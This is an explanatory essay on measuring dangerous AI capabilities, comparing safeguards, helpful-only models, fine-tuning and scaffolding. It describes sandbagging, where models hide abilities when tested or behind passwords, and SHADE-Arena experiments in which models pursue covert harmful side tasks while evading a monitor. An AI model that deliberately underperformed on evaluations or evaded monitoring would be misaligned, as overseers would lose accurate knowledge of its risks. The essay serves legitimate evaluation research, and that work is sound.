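Safeguards reversed the models' ranking on CyberGym. The older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% without safeguards and 7.1% with them. Opus 4.8 was more capable, but it scored lower than Opus 4.7 with safeguards on because its safeguards blocked more. Anyone who tracked progress through the protected versions would have concluded that cyber ability was falling.

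These figures show what a test of the finished product can miss. They don't isolate the effect of the model's trained refusals, which may be much smaller. Anthropic describes refusals in its biology tests but doesn't say how much they affected scores.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns shows more directly what a helpful-only model contributes. The finished Claude Opus 5 refused to run such campaigns, which left open whether it could. Anthropic then tested a helpful-only version, which fell well short of the ability needed to run an operation on its own. Anthropic could then claim that the model lacked this ability, in addition to making a claim about its safeguards. The inability claim is only as strong as the elicitation behind it, but without the helpful-only version Anthropic would have had no evidence for it.

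Developers now sometimes sell the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A low score for Fable 5.1 on those tasks would be weak evidence of what the underlying model can do.

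It is much less clear how often outside evaluators receive a helpful-only version, and there appears to be no public count. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each relaxed some of its own models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI called this common practice for tests of dangerous capabilities. But a model without external filters can still refuse, so relaxing them doesn't show that either company provided a helpful-only version. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Claude Opus 5 itself. The EU code's access rule doesn't settle how often outside evaluators receive helpful-only versions either.

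### Whether a helpful-only model is enough

Some evaluators regard a helpful-only model as the minimum and task fine-tuning as an extra. The independent checklist on dangerous-capability testing takes this view.

Testing a helpful-only model has practical advantages. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle to measuring a model's ability, and a developer can remove them once for all evaluators, then offer the resulting model through an interface without handing over its weights. Because products have normally had basic fine-tuning, a helpful-only model with good tools should also be able to make a serious attempt at most tasks. If the likely attackers can only type prompts, a helpful-only model already gives more help than they would get from the product.

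However, tests of a model that never refuses may still underestimate its capabilities. In the formula above, using a helpful-only model reduces r to zero but doesn't raise p, the success rate on tasks the model attempts. Suppose the danger threshold in the example were 65% instead of 55%. The helpful-only model would score 60% and appear safe. If better tools or training on similar tasks could raise its success rate to 70%, that conclusion would be wrong even though the model never refused. GPT-4 Turbo's gains under Project Naptime came from better scaffolding, which a helpful-only model doesn't provide. UK AISI used both fine-tuning and methods for breaking safeguards, and still said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the most that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

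The reply shows that a helpful-only model isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is necessary, because the missing effort could go into scaffolding instead. The case for requiring fine-tuning needs evidence that it reveals abilities that good prompting of a helpful-only model doesn't.

An experiment in the Opus 4.8 system card gives some evidence that fine-tuning does not always reveal much more capability. It used SHADE-Arena, whose 24 tasks each pair ordinary work with a harmful side task that the model must complete without making a monitor suspicious. At the highest reasoning setting, the ordinary version of Opus 4.8 attempted the side task in only about a third of runs, against about 90% for two earlier Claude models. Anthropic then fine-tuned it on successful covert runs from a different set of tasks. With extended reasoning, the share of side tasks it completed rose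 from 20% to 52%, but the share it completed undetected rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. Other versions of the training did no better.

Anthropic concluded that fine-tuning had made the model much more willing but only slightly better at avoiding detection. A helpful-only version might have shown much of the same gain in completed side tasks without any training on covert work. But Anthropic took the training examples from an earlier snapshot of the same model, so the model could learn little from them that it had not already managed by itself. An attacker with examples from a more skilled model or from human experts might have gained more from fine-tuning.

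## What task fine-tuning adds to a model that is trying

A model that has stopped refusing can still fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the tester cuts it off too soon. For a model that is already trying, premise 2 therefore depends on what task fine-tuning adds to good tools. Several studies measured the same model before and after further work on it, and the gains depended heavily on how much training the model had already received.

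### Estimates from before 2025

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques for improving finished models. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to bring the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

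CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a model without the technique would need to reach the improved score. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its CEG on those tests is above 20.

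| Technique | Changes the weights? | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffolding (LATS) | No | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
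| Toolformer | Yes | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Yes | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Yes | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Prompting and scaffolding brought gains of roughly the same order as most of the fine-tuning methods, but they cost more each time the model ran, whereas fine-tuning cost a modest sum once. The largest estimated gain was for InstructGPT, which used basic fine-tuning rather than training on a tested task. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any individual estimate. They also warned that most of these techniques help only in their own domain, unlike a bigger training run, which helps with nearly everything.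 Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, so evaluators today can't expect the same gains from them.

METR (2024) measured how much OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4's performance as an agent. It tested the agents on 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and hard science questions, none of which it had used while building them. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. With the same simple scaffolding, the raw pre-trained GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably calculated before rounding, and compares it to the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

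METR then tried to improve on the June 2023 version and reached 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the six-point margins on the two scores are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points. The best agent also combined scaffolding with fine-tuning. At each step, GPT-4 proposed eight possible actions, and a reward model, a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

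The 26 points are a strong argument for basic fine-tuning, which is mostly what OpenAI's post-training supplied, but they are little evidence about further training on a particular task. They may also be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and kept some task families only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded in them at least once. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which allowed only supervised training, and it never used human demonstrations to train the model that chose the actions.

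### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

By the time OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, developers were giving their products far more post-training than before. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

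The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero with little harm to its general ability, which gave them a helpful-only version to test alongside the others. They then trained the model further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

The researchers trained the model on biology questions while it had access to a web browser, and its scores rose substantially on many tests. The largest rise was on a set of long written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights were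 unpublished, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and a browser could therefore have found much of the gain without biology training, though perhaps not all, since the training also taught the model to browse better. Using more computation at run time, by having several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer, didn't improve the score.

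In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty. Its score on the professional challenges, which they had held out of training, rose by less than the margin of error. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Without hints, every model they tested, including o3, failed on all five.

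The researchers then tried other methods, and none added more than four percentage points:

- supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger internal model;
- having the model propose several next steps and choose the best of them;
- letting it attempt each challenge repeatedly.

Based on the repeated attempts, the model would need an estimated 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

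The two domains differ mainly in what limited the model. The model had never refused a cyber task, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing hardly helped. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and what it found helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, and Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a little more cyber training did not change much.

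According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not taken the model to OpenAI's "High" level in either domain. This is the best public evidence against premise 2 for a well-trained model, since a large developer used its best methods and found little that a good helpful-only test would have missed. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it supported releasing the model, although the team did seek comments from METR and SecureBio.

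The researchers also list limits of the study. Their cyber training set was small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, although earlier research had got better results from agents that delegate work to other agents. The cyber result is also a poor guide to whether training beats scaffolding, because neither method changed the score much.

### Better scaffolds and longer runs

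*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of methods. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a mid-sized open-weight model, and gave each method the same budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. They split 90 capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition into 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

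Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%.

For the fine-tuning arm, Wei and colleagues let the model attempt the development tasks, then trained it on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through this set, the fine-tuned model beat the original on the test tasks at every value of k. After ten passes, its first attempts at the development tasks had improved further, but its answers had become more alike, and it gained less from repeated tries.

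Rewriting the prompt did better still. After each failure, the model revised its own instructions based on what had gone wrong and tried again. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on its first attempt, and the best result within the budget was above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

That comparison favours prompting in one respect. Refining a prompt over many attempts works only if the attacker can start again after a failure and can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Someone trying to break a password on a copied file can do both. An attacker facing a login page that locks the account after a few errors may get only one attempt, and so has to improve the agent beforehand by training it or redesigning its scaffolding. Wei and colleagues found that such preparation takes more computation. Their test was also small, with each task worth nearly three points, and they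 used one of the simplest forms of fine-tuning. They name reinforcement learning as a stronger method that future work could try.

Much of the evidence since then concerns how long an agent may run. UK AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that many earlier models stopped improving quickly when it raised their token budgets, because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluations typically allow. In UK AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Wallace and colleagues saw weaknesses in gpt-oss similar to those of the earlier models, so their finding that extra computation added little may not carry over to newer agents.

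*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger compute budgets brought substantial gains on some benchmarks and small ones on others. Its main figures combine runs without feedback and runs in which the model learned its score after each submission, which is more help than many attackers would have. The Decoder reported that every model levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. An attacker with a biology question usually can't check an answer at a keyboard, so longer runs are a weaker substitute for training in biology than in hacking.

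Even in cybersecurity, the gains from larger computing budgets are uneven. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with each increase in the budget, and the researchers saw no ceiling. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A substantially larger budget hardly raised its success rate, so running out of tokens doesn't show that an agent was close to succeeding.

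Good scaffolding matters most when an agent lacks basic information about its surroundings. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, 39–65% of runs without scaffolding ended within three steps. With full scaffolding, the top five models were within 10 points of each other, a much smaller difference than scaffolding made. In the 72 runs reported in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote scaffolds for a weaker one. The gains were large and reliable but shrank as the target model improved, because a better model makes fewer errors that a scaffold can correct. If the advantage of fine-tuning has shrunk for strong agents, the advantage of scaffolding has probably shrunk for the same reason.

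Training can still improve on prompting. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a helper model that monitors an agent as it works and corrects its course. The helper raised the average score by 1.84 points with prompting alone and by 6.66 points after reinforcement learning, which gave the best result on all seven benchmarks. Training the helper to imitate successful corrections worked less well. An evaluator who can't train the model under test might still use this method, since only the helper needs training and it could be an open-weight model.

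Further training can also make a model worse. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a study of training models for cyber work, compares two existing models that were further trained from the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The original solved 19.68% of a set of university-level capture-the-flag challenges, while one of the further-trained models solved 23.40% and the other only 4.79%. An evaluator who fine-tunes once, with a poor recipe, may get a lower score than prompting would have given, and should report the higher of the two.

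No published study appears to have compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same dangerous tasks, with equal effort on each, in a frontier model from 2026. The closest is Anthropic's fine-tuning of Claude Opus 4.8 on covert side tasks, which made the model much more willing to do them but barely better at avoiding detection. The evidence suggests that a modest amount of task fine-tuning adds little to an agent that already has extensive general training and good tools, and more to one that lacks them. How much a larger effort with expert data would add is unknown.

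### Revealing an ability or teaching one

A clear gain from fine-tuning can reflect what the model could already do or what the training data added. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on a billion tokens of virology papers and then gives it a virology test. The score would probably rise a good deal, perhaps even if the model had read the same papers in pre-training, because it would have seen them more recently. A critic could fairly ask whether every model would pass a knowledge test after enough training of this kind. If so, the result would reflect the training data more than the model.

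Experiments suggest that a model doesn't pick up missing knowledge quite so easily. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed material on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, from the text they used to pre-train models. These models still scored low on tests related to biological threats after as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, almost a third of the billion tokens in the thought experiment. Removing less material may make no difference, though. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability, although OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training by about half.

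One way to separate revealing an ability from teaching it is to ask whether the model had anything of the kind before training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws the line at training itself. An ability is latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal signals, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This rule is easy to apply, but by definition it counts every gain from fine-tuning as teaching. It also gives an odd answer for password-locked models, such as those that Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built to test elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game*. A tester who lacked the password and could recover the hidden ability only by training would have to call it absent, although the researchers know it is there.

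Another test of novelty is to give the original model many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after a common kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. The trained models did better on the first attempt. But with enough attempts, the original models could find all the lines of reasoning the trained ones used, and they solved some problems the trained ones no longer could. The training had mostly made good answers more frequent.

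*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the test but disputes that the limit is fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model has already produced, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, which are the ones at the edge of its ability. If a better method lets the model solve such problems in the same large number of attempts, training has moved the limit. The paper claims that curriculum training can do this.

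The novelty test also depends on a budget, because someone has to choose the number of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, 256 attempts will find a solution about 2.5% of the time and 30,000 attempts about 95% of the time. A researcher who stops at 256 will usually conclude that training taught the model something new, while one who continues to 30,000 will usually conclude that it revealed an ability the model already had. The test can also miss what matters to a victim. An attacker with one chance at a live network gains a great deal from training that raises the first-attempt success rate from 1% to 50%, even if the model could already succeed occasionally.

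The alternative is to make the budget explicit, and call an ability latent if a small, stated amount of training brings it out. An early version appears in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), which asks whether a fine-tuning set far smaller than the pre-training data is enough to turn an existing ability into correct answers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a more exact one. They measure the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a target score on a task. If C(T_δ | θ) is that length for task T, target score δ and a model with weights θ, then the model is adaptable to the task within a budget of b bits when

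C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b

The definition puts prompting and fine-tuning on a single scale because the program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. In experiments on three open-weight models, programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one image, were enough for strong performance on some of the mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks. A billion tokens of virology papers, at roughly four bytes a token, come to about 4 gigabytes, more than 26,000 times as much. Any definition that treats 151 kilobytes as small would count the virology training as teaching.

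Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, so researchers can only show that some program of a given length works. Failing to find one does not prove that none exists, just as failing to elicit a capability does not prove that a model lacks it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no principled way to choose a single cut-off, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score.

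Scores before and after training can't settle the question either, because a latent ability and an absent one may look the same at the start. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at how the model improves along the way. As it trains, they record how badly it predicts each new answer, measured in bits, before learning from that answer. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need to predict the same number of fresh answers:

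EDL = (sum of the costs during training) − n × (average cost per answer after training)

EDL stands for excess description length, and n is the number of training examples. The result is the amount of useful information the model took from the data.

Suppose two models are each trained on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first model understands the task after one example and has a loss of 0.1 bits on each of the other 99, for a total of 10.9 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 gives an EDL of 0.9 bits. The second model improves steadily and has a total loss of 55 bits, so its EDL is 45 bits. The two models have the same score as each other both before and after training, but training seems to have revealed an ability the first model already had and taught the second model a new one.

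*Bits That Count* reports that real models behave in both ways. Where training reveals an ability, a few bits from a single example can bring out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap it measured. Donoway and colleagues caution that their measure depends on the training method, and that a model may need many bits at first merely because it is learning the format of the answers.

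The training method also matters when a rule limits the amount of fine-tuning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems raises a model's mathematics score far higher than training on millions of worked examples does. A limit of "5,000 examples" could therefore permit very different amounts of elicitation. A usable limit would have to specify the kind of training, the amount and source of the data, and the computing power.

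The budget definition is better for safety testing because evaluators can take the cut-off from the threat model, whereas the theory doesn't give one. A virology test after a billion tokens of training is informative only if the attacker in the threat model could assemble and use that much text.

### Held-out tests and contamination

A budget only helps if evaluators test the model on tasks held out from training. These tasks have to resemble the training tasks closely enough for the skill to carry over. In the 2023 study of fine-tuning, an ability is only "weakly relevant" if the model gives correct answers on the training examples but not on the wider range of tasks. A model might learn, for instance, that the longest option in a multiple-choice set is usually correct, and apply that rule to a held-out test written by the same people.

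The cyber experiment by Wallace and colleagues is an example of careful fine-tuning. They trained the model on one group of challenges, used a different benchmark to decide when to stop, and saved the professional challenges for the final score. Beforehand, they removed tasks from the benchmark that overlapped with the other two sets. Using a benchmark to choose when to stop is a way of fitting the model to it, so they couldn't also use that benchmark for the final score.

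The model could also browse the web, where contestants often publish solutions. The researchers had o3 list the sites that carried solutions or source code for each challenge and blocked them. They also blocked any page containing the answer or the challenge's name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser. For biology, they commissioned a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from PhD scientists, who wrote down laboratory protocols that they had used and that nobody could find online. Other experts checked the results, and 52 protocols remained, each with three questions.

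None of this protects against contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers are in the model's pre-training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a comparison between published capture-the-flag benchmarks and live competitions. The comparison identified 71 cases of memorised solutions, and removing them lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points.

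Contamination makes a model look more capable, so it makes evaluators less likely to conclude wrongly that the model lacks a capability. It does more harm when they compare fine-tuning with prompting, because it can distort the result in either direction. If the model already remembers many answers, its score before fine-tuning is too high, which leaves less room for improvement. If the training set overlaps with the test set, the gain from fine-tuning is too large. Fine-tuning might also make a model more likely to recall solutions it had memorised earlier, which would look like a new skill.

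Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing new tasks or using contests held after the model's training data ended. The survey lists one scaffolded agent that finished first among 22 entrants in a live competition and solved 86.7% of the challenges, so strong results don't always depend on memorized solutions. But new tasks are expensive to write, and each becomes less useful once its solution is public.

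## Whether fine-tuning sets an upper limit on capability

New tasks protect a test against memorised answers, but not against a model that could solve the tasks and doesn't. Premise 3, that fine-tuning gives a more trustworthy bound than prompting, rests largely on the risk of such a model, because task fine-tuning has often added little to well-trained models that were already trying to solve the tasks. A fine-tuned score is still a lower bound, but it is a better guide to capability than a prompted score if fine-tuning reliably reveals abilities that prompting misses. Researchers have tested this by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

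### Why sandbagging would defeat prompting

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) calls it "sandbagging" whenever a model conceals what it can do, and describes several ways this could happen. A model might reason that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, and hold back. A dishonest developer might train a model to fail safety tests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident. Training meant to delete dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model to stop refusing openly may leave it failing tasks without saying so.

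Suppose a model could solve 70% of a set of dangerous tasks but solves only 40% whenever the prompt looks like a safety test. An evaluator tries 50 such prompts and gets scores between 36% and 44%. The scores agree because the model held back each time, so they don't show that its limit is near 40%. Better tools may not help, because a model that is holding back can misuse them too.

A helpful-only model can still sandbag. Redwood Research distinguishes habits that would appear during helpful-only training, which would remove them, from habits concentrated on a few tasks. An aversion to causing harm probably affects enough tasks for the training to remove it, as long as the developer includes some dangerous ones. But a model could sandbag only on the most important evaluations, which helpful-only training may never cover.

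Evaluators might instead try to catch the model holding back. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this is difficult because sandbagging is a shortfall from the model's true ability, which the evaluators may not know. Clinical psychologists can detect people who fake an impairment without knowing their true ability, by looking for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this test to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25, so it would pass this check.

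Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in the way prompting does, because it pushes the model towards good answers whatever caused the earlier bad ones. Redwood Research expects this to work quickly on simple sandbagging. If a model does badly because of reasoning like "this is a test, so I should fail", training can reduce its errors by removing that reasoning, and the model shouldn't need many examples to learn a rule as simple as "do not sandbag". Checking this prediction requires a model whose true ability the experimenters already know.

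### Hiding an ability behind a password

Password-locked models meet that need. To make one, researchers take a capable model and fine-tune it on two sets of examples at once. For questions that include the password, the examples contain good answers. For the same kind of question without it, they contain the answers of a much weaker model. The finished model performs well for anyone who has the password and looks like the weaker model to everyone else. The researchers can then use an elicitation method that doesn't rely on the password and see how much of the hidden ability it recovers:

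share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 75% of the hidden performance. In an ordinary evaluation, evaluators see only the scores before and after elicitation, so they can't calculate this share.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining the mistake in faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used separate sets of problems to lock the models, elicit the ability, and compute the final score.

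On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance if the training repeated it many times. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 made little further difference. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the correct letter out of four gives the training algorithm at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise, whereas a page of working code shows what a serious attempt looks like.

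The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own hidden ability, however many examples they saw. On code critiques, even good reference answers left the model well below its hidden ability, probably because it had learned to write its best critiques through reinforcement learning and couldn't imitate the reference answers well. In 2024 Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded from their results that a low score after this kind of training is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it appears.

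Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from a single subject usually recovered as much performance as fine-tuning on examples from every subject, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password. Results on MMLU were less consistent. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the others, a finding that proved important in later work.

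Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each round, a program kept the best 64, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of the hidden ability on coding and critiques, but only if the locked model already succeeded often enough. If 10% of its answers are correct, a round yields about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set, but if only 0.1% are correct, it yields less than one on average, and wrong answers chosen at random fill the rest. Roughly this happened in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one and produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

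### Where prompting was enough

Fine-tuning recovered the ability in these models, but the study couldn't show that prompting would have failed. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts, so they warned that the models were a poor test of prompting.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering, and several kinds of fine-tuning. Some of the prompts included solved examples. Activation steering pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs. They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a kind that is harder to unlock, which they made with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal signals on chosen material instead of only changing its answers.

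On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability even from the circuit-broken models, while steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from those models. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective approach across the study. An evaluator who relied on multiple-choice tests could therefore have concluded that prompting fully replaces fine-tuning, and would have been wrong about longer tasks, which are closer to what an attacker needs.

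The result only slightly weakens the case for requiring fine-tuning on every test. Whether prompting works seems to depend on both the task and how the capability came to be hidden, and an evaluator testing a new model doesn't know how its capabilities might be hidden.

### UK AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, ran a harder test of this in which one team hid models' abilities and another looked for them. The red team of three or four people built five models, and a blue team of similar size had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, capture-the-flag challenges and tic-tac-toe.

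Two of the models were sandbaggers, which the red team made by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did this across many tasks unless a password came before the prompt. Oak did it only on capture-the-flag challenges, and only when the list of tools had the usual indentation of four spaces. With two spaces, it stopped underperforming. To mislead the blue team, the red team also taught some models odd but harmless habits, such as using many double negatives or switching between languages. One harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama with its parameter count padded.

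In the first phase the blue team had 160 hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal signals. In the second phase it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was.

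| Model | What it really was | Confidence without training | Confidence with training | Right in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Yes |
| Oak | Sandbagger on capture-the-flag only | 93% | 49% | No |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% | Yes |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% | No |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% | No |

Without training, the blue team was right about only one model out of five, Oak, and it described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". It had relied mainly on prompting. It put solved examples in the prompt, tried sixteen other system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, and looked for suspicious jumps in the score. But Cedar improved less than Yew and the small reference Llama, which had no hidden capabilities. The only jump that suggested the right conclusion was an 8-point rise in Oak's capture-the-flag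 score. The probes gave strong and correct signals on Cedar, but the team didn't trust them because the double negatives also triggered them.

The blue team fine-tuned the models on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a task of the kind being tested. Cedar's scores rose by roughly as much as sandbagging had lowered them, and always ended up higher than its scores with the password. This method restored full performance every time the researchers tried it on a sandbagging model, which is the best evidence for premise 3.

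The blue team misjudged Oak because fine-tuning on the wrong tasks gave it false reassurance. It ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag tasks, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming instead and checked whether its hacking score rose. The score didn't rise, so the team lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49% and cleared it, although Oak was sandbagging. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one capture-the-flag demonstration and its score rose by about 35 points.

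That gain was larger than unlocking the hidden ability could explain, because the password was worth only 13 points. The share recovered was about 270% by the measure above. Training must also have improved Oak's performance in some other way, perhaps by teaching it to use the tools properly. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation, which tends to inflate a score. An overshoot is the safer error for an evaluator who wants a cautious bound, but it means that the size of a gain is weak evidence of how much a model was hiding.

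Harmless models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab by 10 points on the science questions and the reference Llama by 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it had occurred. That is acceptable for an evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model is, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether its model is deceiving it.

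Training the models never to refuse cut refusals almost to zero, but the sandbaggers got no better and most scores dropped. This supports the view that a helpful-only model is no safeguard against sandbagging. Hofstätter and colleagues, among others, had recovered hidden ability with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used examples much closer to the final test.

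### Whether built models resemble real ones

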